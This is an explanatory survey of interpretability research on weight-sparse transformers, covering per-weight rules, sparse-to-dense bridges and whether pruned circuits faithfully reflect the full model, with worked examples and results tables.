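These circuits show what some weights do on particular tasks, but the same weights may do other things elsewhere. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim tested whether a short rule could describe when a single MLP weight matters across all of a model's usual text.

The researchers set one weight to zero and recorded which of the model's predictions changed most. Another language model then examined the text at those positions, with eight tokens of context on either side, and wrote up to 100 candidate rules. Each rule is a short Python function that returns true or false for every token, for example by checking whether the token is "import" or "from".

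To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the rule returned true. If $L_0$ is the original loss, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ the loss after this partial restoration, then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

They also repeated the calculation with the weight restored only where the rule returned false, and called the result the inverse. A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. Its score is the lower of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse, and the rule passes if its score is at least 0.75.

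Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.00040. Restoring it only where the rule is true leaves an increase of 0.00004, so the recovery is 0.9. Restoring it only where the rule is false leaves an increase of 0.00036, so the inverse is 0.1. The rule therefore scores 0.9.

A rule that always returned true would score perfectly without explaining anything, so a rule may return true for at most half of the tokens. A random rule that returned true for exactly half of them would score about 0.5 and fail.

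Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested samples of nonzero weights from four models. One was a model of Gao and colleagues with about 99% of its weights at zero. Drori's sparse and dense models have the same architecture and come from the same collection of stories. The fourth was Pythia-70M, an ordinary small language model. The strictest test required a weight's average score on ten new samples of text to pass reliably:

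| Model | Text used to write the rules | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an earlier summary of the work, reported rates of 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which match the results for one new sample. The stricter test lowers all the rates but widens the relative gap between sparse and dense models, because many rules for dense weights had passed by chance.

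Drori's two models provide the fairest comparison, since the other two differ in their text and vocabulary as well as their sparsity. A nonzero weight was about six times as likely to pass in the sparse model as in the dense one. The sparse model still has fewer interpretable weights in total, because only about 20 of every 1,000 weights are nonzero. About 2 of those 20 would pass, compared with about 15 of every 1,000 weights in the dense model. The sparse model's advantage is that someone trying to understand it has far fewer unexplained weights to deal with.

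The absolute rates are also less certain than the order of the models. Using a different language model to write the rules changed some rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the order stayed the same.

### Why most weights fail the test

Even in the sparse models, at least 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test. One reason is that many have almost no measurable effect. If removing a weight changes the loss by less than about 0.000001, random error can easily determine its score. Among the sparse models' most influential weights, those whose removal changes the loss by at least 0.0001, roughly a quarter passed. The dense models had very few weights with such large effects, so part of the difference between sparse and dense models may be that influential weights are easier to test.

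Weak effects cannot be the whole explanation, because about three quarters of the influential weights in the sparse models failed too. The rules themselves can check for particular tokens nearby, but they can't easily express whether a phrase refers to a person or keep track of something that started much earlier.

One weight in the string-closing circuit discourages the model from closing a string too early. The best rule that looked only at the current token scored −0.98, because the same quotation mark can open or close a string. Allowing the rule to look back up to eight tokens raised the score to 0.83. Other weights may fail the test because they need a still more flexible rule or because they have several unrelated roles, and the test does not distinguish these cases.

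Single weights can still reveal more than a neuron's activity. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model seems to detect numbers. It has nine nonzero input weights, and different weights respond to one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

A neuron in Drori's sparse model appears to detect verbs of speech, such as "said" and "whispered". It has 86 nonzero input weights, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 with the strongest effects. Six increase its activity on verbs of speech, while three reduce it on verbs such as "thought" and "believed". Most of the others respond to punctuation. Some of these weights did not pass the test individually, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim partly inferred their roles from similar weights. The rules describe when a weight matters, but not how the rest of the network uses its contribution.

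### Bridges to dense models

Weight-sparse training is hard to use for large models because it takes so much computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both in training and in use. Modern chips are fast because they multiply large blocks of numbers at once, and scattered nonzero weights don't fit into such blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits for multiplying dense matrices are about 16 times as fast as the rest of the chip. The training method also calculates updates for all the zero weights, so the zeros save little work.

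Better software could reduce the gap, but Gao and colleagues do not expect models with scattered zeros ever to be as efficient as dense ones, so they doubt anyone will train the most capable models this way. In the longer term, they aim to build a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020. Researchers could use it to learn what kinds of circuits to look for in other models.

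Studying sparse models would help explain dense models only if the two use similar circuits. One piece of evidence that they do is that the same tokens tend to be easy or hard for both to predict, about as consistently as for two dense models trained from different random starting weights. But models with different circuits could also make similar errors, because some tokens are hard to predict.

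A more direct approach is to train a sparse model to imitate an existing dense one, layer by layer. Between each pair of matching layers, Gao and colleagues placed a bridge, a pair of learned maps that translate activations from one model to the other. If $h_i^d$ and $h_i^s$ are the dense and sparse activations at layer $i$, and $f_i$ and $g_i$ are the two maps, part of the training loss is

$$\sum_i \Big(\text{error}\big(f_i(h_i^d),\,h_i^s\big) + \text{error}\big(g_i(h_i^s),\,h_i^d\big)\Big)$$

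where the error is a normalised squared distance. Other terms require the models to work together. The dense model processes the text up to some layer, a bridge translates its activations, and the sparse model completes the prediction. The same has to work in the opposite direction.

They tried this with a four-layer dense model. In a bridged sparse model, they found a channel that distinguishes single from double quotation marks, and calculated how its activation would change if a double-quoted string were single-quoted. They translated this change through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model then became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark.

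In another test, they changed a channel that shows whether a line begins with a word such as "if" or "while" and should therefore end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to write a colon after "return True", where it should have started a new line, though the effect was weaker.

The experiments show that a channel in a sparse model can identify a useful direction in a dense one, but not that the dense model calculates this direction in the same way. Training explicitly rewards the dense model for correct predictions from translated activations, so translated changes should influence its output. Gao and colleagues also chose both channels by hand and describe the results as preliminary. A stronger test would use the sparse circuit to predict a surprising error in its dense partner, as they did with long lists in separately trained models.

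A bridge connects the sparse model to the original, so researchers can test an explanation on both. In contrast, the sparse attention training of Draye and colleagues changed many of GPT-2's important heads.

### Concepts that remain mixed, and larger models

Sparse weights reduce superposition but do not eliminate it. In the more complex tasks, Gao and colleagues found concepts spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though this happened much less than in dense models. They suggest that their models may still be too narrow, with thousands of channels compared with the millions of features in large sparse autoencoders. But a small amount of sharing might also be the most efficient solution, in which case widening the models would not remove it.

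Many nodes also carry information in how strongly they activate. In the bracket task, one node has three distinct activation levels, depending on whether the text is outside a list, inside a flat list or inside a nested list. The activations of some attention channels grow gradually through the text, which helps a head favour recent tokens. An explanation of such a node must cover both its level and the inputs that activate it.

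Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits interpretable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues list this as an open problem in their 2026 survey. Researchers have since applied the training method to other kinds of text, but with less extreme sparsity. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses a model with about 416 million weights that predicts steps in computer-checked mathematical proofs. In its sparsest version, 90% of the weights are zero, which leaves roughly 40 million nonzero weights.

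Moderate sparsity may not be enough to produce clear circuits. As a comparison for their own factorisation method, Yan and colleagues trained a model of GPT-2's size on web text with about 68% of its weights at zero. On two of their four tasks, removing the circuit they found hardly reduced the model's preference for the right answer, and sometimes increased it. Their model also lacked the rule that sets most activations to zero, and it trained on 2.9 billion tokens, compared with the 35 billion in the full dataset of Gao and colleagues, so the result doesn't show which difference was responsible for the unclear circuits.

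Even in much sparser models, a circuit found for one wording of a task may not explain how the model handles another. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) tested openly released models, apparently from Gao and colleagues' experiments, in which 3.7 million of 110 million weights are nonzero. When the researchers used different sentence templates for the same task, the circuits overlapped little, and limiting the activations as well as the weights did not solve the problem.

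## Whether a pruned circuit shows what the full model does

Researchers usually find a circuit by removing parts of a model for as long as it still gives the right answers. The smaller model that remains can do the task, but it may do it differently from the full model. In that case, an accurate explanation of how the circuit works would not describe how the full model does the task.

### Sufficiency, necessity and faithfulness

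A circuit is sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else is ablated, and necessary if the behaviour disappears when only the circuit is ablated. Neither property guarantees that the circuit is faithful to what the full model does.

A very small circuit can be enough to perform a task. In *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) extracted circuits that kept 93–100% of a language model's performance on a task with 1–7% of its weights and connections.

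Papers use these terms differently. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) call a circuit faithful if it is sufficient, meaning that it performs a task as well as the whole model. They also ask whether it contains every node the model uses for the task (completeness) and no irrelevant ones (minimality). Their study of GPT-2 small introduced indirect object identification, a task that many later papers use. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary".

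### The right answer by a different route

A small example shows how a circuit can be sufficient and necessary without being faithful. Suppose a model reads two names and must choose "her" or "him" to match the first. Three units add to a score, and a positive total means "her":

- Unit 1 adds 2 if the first name is female and −2 if it is male.
- Unit 2 adds 2 if the second name is male and −2 if it is female.
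- Unit 3 adds the opposite of unit 2.

Units 2 and 3 always cancel, so the second name never affects the model's answer.

| Names | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Full model | Unit 2 alone | Without unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rita, Leo | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 (her) | 2 (her) | 0 |
| Leo, Rita | −2 | −2 | 2 | −2 (him) | −2 (him) | 0 |
| Rita, Mia | 2 | −2 | 2 | 2 (her) | −2 (him) | 4 (her) |

Unit 2 uses the second name and gives the wrong answer for two women, but it looks like the whole circuit if a researcher tests only prompts with one man and one woman. On these prompts, unit 2 alone gives the right answer because the removed units 1 and 3 happen to cancel, and without unit 2 the model favours neither answer. Mean ablation would not help, because each unit's average over a balanced set of these prompts is zero.

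### Drori's tests of weight-sparse circuits

Drori found failures of this kind when applying the pruning method of Gao and colleagues to the weight-sparse models trained on children's stories. Two of Drori's three tasks involved choosing a pronoun, and the third involved choosing between a question mark and a full stop. Sparse training mostly led to smaller circuits on these tasks, and the circuits looked interpretable. Drori then tested in four ways whether they reflected the full model.

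Drori tested pruning on a nonsense version of a pronoun task. In the ordinary version, the model reads a phrase about a named person and continues it with "he" or "she". Drori changed the correct answers to "is" for men and "when" for women. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers with over 95% accuracy, although there is no reason to expect the full model to give them. This is possible because there are more than $10^{87}$ ways to choose 30 nodes from 10,000. Masks on random weights succeed for a similar reason.

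The real task needed only about 10 nodes, so circuit size still gave some information about the model. Nonsense tasks could therefore serve as a control, as shuffled copies do for weight graphs. A circuit for a real task would be convincing only if it were much smaller than circuits for comparable nonsense tasks.

Drori also found a circuit that left out an important attention pattern. In the full model, one head attends strongly from the last token to the person's name. The pruned circuit contained no query or key nodes for this head, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the head's remaining value nodes were active almost only on names, so averaging over all the tokens picked up little else. An explanation based on this circuit would miss how the full model finds the name.

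Some nodes changed roles after pruning. In one pruned circuit, a node identified questions and helped choose the punctuation. In the full model, the same node's activation at the end of a sentence did not predict whether the sentence was a question. Another node responded to female names in the pruned model and to male names in the full one.

The last test resembled the example with three units. The model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, and Drori searched for circuits using only prompts with one man and one woman. On these prompts, a circuit can answer correctly by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starts and kept the 77 circuits with a low enough loss. On new prompts with two people of the same gender, many of these circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near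 zero. The full model gave the correct pronoun 81% on average, so it must mostly have used the first name.

Drori takes these results as evidence against the pruning algorithm, not against sparse training. A sparse model may contain simple circuits that the algorithm fails to isolate. The results also apply less directly to the circuits of Gao and colleagues, because they used mean ablation and Drori used zero ablation. Still, the evidence that sparse models have smaller circuits comes mainly from this kind of pruning, so the comparison of circuit sizes needs repeating with a more faithful method.

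### How LayerNorm magnifies the remaining units

LayerNorm gives pruning one way to cheat. Suppose ten units each add 1 to the residual stream in the direction of the right answer, while everything else in the stream has a size of 100. LayerNorm divides by the total size, apart from a constant factor. If pruning keeps one of the ten units and shrinks the rest of the stream to 5, the signal becomes stronger:

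| Model | Right direction | Rest of the stream | Signal after LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 10 | 100 | 0.10 |
| Pruned | 1 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Pruned, with the full model's scale | 1 | 5 | 0.01 |

After pruning, a unit that supplied a tenth of the evidence seems to supply all of it. Drori confirmed that the residual stream was smaller in pruned models. To prevent the effect, Drori ran the full model on each batch of text, saved the numbers LayerNorm divided by, and used them in the pruned model. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

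Freezing the scale did not reliably make the circuits faithful. With the scale frozen, the circuits did better on same-gender prompts in a model with 3,072 channels but worse in one with 1,024. Drori suspects the settings chosen for each search may have influenced this difference. Freezing the scale also does not address units that cancel each other, as in the three-unit example.

### Why the choice of ablation changes the circuit

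Unlike mean ablation, zero ablation also removes whatever a unit contributes equally to every input. For example, in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), the small language model Qwen3-0.6B had to choose a country's capital from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from other questions also had almost no effect. Their activations were nearly the same on every question, so they supported the right answer but apparently carried no information about the particular country.

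Whether such neurons belong in the circuit depends on what the circuit is supposed to explain. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show this with a tiny transformer built from a known program. One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit must include the edge. Resample ablation substitutes activations from another input, which carry the same positions, so the circuit can leave the edge out. When Miller and colleagues matched the expected circuit to the type of ablation, three automatic search methods recovered it perfectly.

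Drori found that zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation, even though the circuits must then supply these constants themselves. A likely reason is that under mean ablation, all the removed nodes still add their average output, which favours words that are common in general text, and the circuit has to overcome this background. Zero ablation removes the background and shrinks the stream, so LayerNorm magnifies the units that remain. In hindsight, Drori thinks mean ablation may have given more faithful circuits, but they would have had about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name.

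The choice of ablation method also affects the scores of existing circuits. Wang and colleagues reported that their indirect-object circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2's preference for the right name. Miller and colleagues repeated the test, varying whether they ablated nodes or edges, which replacement values they used, and whether they ablated every token position. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%.

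A circuit's score also depends on whether results are averaged before or after dividing by the full model's. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 points on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's margins are 2 and 3. Dividing the totals gives a score of 100%, but averaging the two percentages gives 175%. Neither figure shows that the circuit differs from the model on both prompts. The indirect-object circuit's scores also varied widely between prompts, so its average concealed many mismatches with the model.

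Some later comparisons also depend on the ablation method. When Zhang replaced activations with ones from other images instead of with averages, one 90% sparse vision transformer no longer had clearly larger circuits than the dense model.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even with a fixed ablation, a search for a circuit may have many correct answers. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and 85 circuits gave perfect answers. On average, each could be read as a sequence of logical operations in more than 500 ways.

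Larger networks had more explanations, and networks that had to learn several functions at once had fewer. Choosing the sparsest circuit still did not single out one explanation. However, the test only required circuits to be sufficient. Many of the 85 are probably nested inside one another, since adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit. Méloux and colleagues also caution that toy networks may not be representative of language models.

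In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in GPT-2. They searched for circuits repeatedly, penalising each search for reusing edges from earlier ones. For the indirect-object task, they found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both reached 100% accuracy under zero ablation. The two shared only 96 edges, though random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. Removing either circuit reduced the model's accuracy to about 46%, no better than guessing between the two names.

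Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains many mechanisms for the task, all active in normal use, but their figures also allow a less favourable reading. Removing the first circuit left about 93% of the second circuit's edges in place, yet the model failed. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off. If the rest of the model interferes, the circuits may resemble units 1 and 2 in the earlier example. Those units are both sufficient and necessary on the original prompts, although only unit 1 explains the model's answers.

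A much smaller circuit from the same study has three edges, which run from the input through the first MLP layer to attention head 10.7, and from there to the output. On its own, this circuit reached 86.7% accuracy. But Wang and colleagues had found that head 10.7 lowers the score of whichever name it attends to, and works against the right answer in the full model.

The circuit probably succeeds because it leaves out the inputs to the head's queries and keys. Without them, the head should attend equally to every token. John appears twice in the sentence and Mary once, so the head lowers John's score more, and the circuit picks Mary. If so, the circuit gets the right answer by a method that the full model does not use.

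Finding different circuits may also matter less if they all do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different but functionally interchangeable circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Changing the inputs could make a search return a different circuit even though the model was doing the same thing. An explanation of what one circuit computes might therefore apply to the others, although a list of its edges would not.

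The number of alternatives may depend on how confident the model is. Yavuz tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through its hero, Simba, to the answer "Scar". Giving 12 neurons the activations they had on a question about the hero often changed the answer to "Simba". Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of these neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the model's preference, two non-overlapping subsets could each do so alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident, but in 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence threshold after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation.

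### Attention heads or MLP layers

Two methods can also give different accounts of how the same model does the indirect-object task. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the model's behaviour on the task to 26 attention heads. In their account, some heads detect that John appears twice, others stop later heads from attending to John, and a last group copies the remaining name, Mary, to the output.

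Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, instead describe the circuit as dominated by MLP computation. They trained masks over whole attention and MLP blocks, single heads and single neurons all at once. A removed node received its activation from a similar prompt with a different correct answer. The three tasks they studied in GPT-2 led to different arrangements, or topologies, across its 12 layers, numbered from 0:

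| Task | Layers with attention | Layers with MLPs | Heads kept, of 144 | MLP neurons kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0, 3, 5, 7, 9, 10 | 0, 1, 5, 6, 8, 11 | 34 | 26% |
| Pronoun for a name | 0, 3–11 | 0, 3, 7 | 32 | 9% |
| Later year | 0, 6–9 | 0, 1, 8–11 | 9 | 9% |

The pronoun circuit relies mostly on attention after the first few layers. The circuit for choosing a later year skips layers 2 to 5, so the residual stream must carry information across them unchanged. The indirect-object circuit keeps by far the most MLP neurons.

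The disagreement with Wang and colleagues is smaller than the word "dominated" suggests. The indirect-object circuit keeps six attention blocks and six MLP blocks. Four layers keep only the MLP and four keep only attention. The circuit has 34 heads, compared with 26 in the standard account, and it keeps attention in layers 9 and 10, where Wang and colleagues found the heads that copy the name.

Much of the remaining difference comes from the choice of what to test. Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs running in their main experiments, so their circuit consists of 26 heads and every MLP in the model. GPT-2 could no longer do the task when they removed all the MLPs after the first layer. The heads may explain how names move through the model while the MLPs provide processing that the heads need. Haider and colleagues' method could remove this processing, so they had to include it in their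 circuit.

Some of that processing may not be specific to the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that circuits for different tasks, when made of whole heads and MLP blocks, consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. Removing one task's circuit damaged performance on an unrelated task about as much as removing the unrelated task's own circuit. This could explain why all three of Haider and colleagues' circuits include the first MLP, but not why the indirect-object circuit includes nearly three times as many MLP neurons as the others.

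The training objective may also have changed the circuit. Haider and colleagues rewarded the circuit both for matching the full model's predictions and for preferring the right name by a wide margin. Their circuit has no attention in the last layer, where the full model has one of the heads that Wang and colleagues found to make the right answer less likely. Removing such a head can improve the score while making the circuit less faithful.

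In the newer Llama 3.2 1B, Haider and colleagues found heads with roles similar to those in the standard account, and five searches from different random starts gave very similar circuits. This makes it less likely that their results are accidents of the search. To compare the two GPT-2 circuits directly, one could run both on the same prompts with the same ablation, then swap their MLPs to see which MLPs the heads depend on.

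### Stricter tests of faithfulness

One way to make a circuit less likely to succeed by accident is to remove different combinations of the nodes outside it, instead of always removing all of them. In the three-unit example, unit 2 gives the right answer when units 1 and 3 are both absent, but removing unit 1 alone leaves a total of zero. Random combinations would often expose this, and an adversarial search would look for it deliberately. Bushnaq and colleagues already use both in their parameter decomposition. The adversarial search needs limits, because it could also break a faithful circuit by exploiting noise. One possible limit is to require the same removals for a whole batch of inputs.

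Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests a more detailed explanation. Researchers state which differences between inputs should not matter to each part of the model, then replace that part's activations with values from inputs that differ only in those ways. If the explanation is right, the model's behaviour should stay the same. If we claim that only unit 2 matters and give units 1 and 3 values from two separately chosen prompts, they no longer reliably cancel, so the answer is wrong a quarter of the time.

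This test can be too strict, as Drori suspects. A circuit with only unit 1 would also fail, because units 2 and 3 would no longer cancel. To pass, the explanation must state that these two units cancel, so that both receive values from the same prompt. A full test also requires a lot of computation. Miller and colleagues explain that it treats every path from input to output separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

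Another remedy is to make the circuit reproduce all of the model's predictions, not only its choice between two answers. Chen and colleagues compared the two goals using the same search method. On the indirect-object task, the least similar pair of circuits shared 34% of their combined edges when the search aimed to match all predictions, but only 6% when it aimed to get the task right. The circuits that matched all predictions were larger, with about 500 edges instead of 320. More consistent circuits are not necessarily faithful, but this requirement would rule out nonsense answers like Drori's, because the full model does not predict them.

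Tests on new inputs are easier to run and can distinguish rules that agree on the original prompts. Same-gender prompts separate unit 1 from unit 2, and they showed that many of Drori's circuits did not match the full model. The most informative inputs are ones where the circuit predicts that the model will make a mistake. Gao and colleagues used long nested lists in this way to test their bracket circuit. Drori suggests first finding a good measure of faithfulness, then changing the pruning algorithm to satisfy it, and finally checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits than dense ones.
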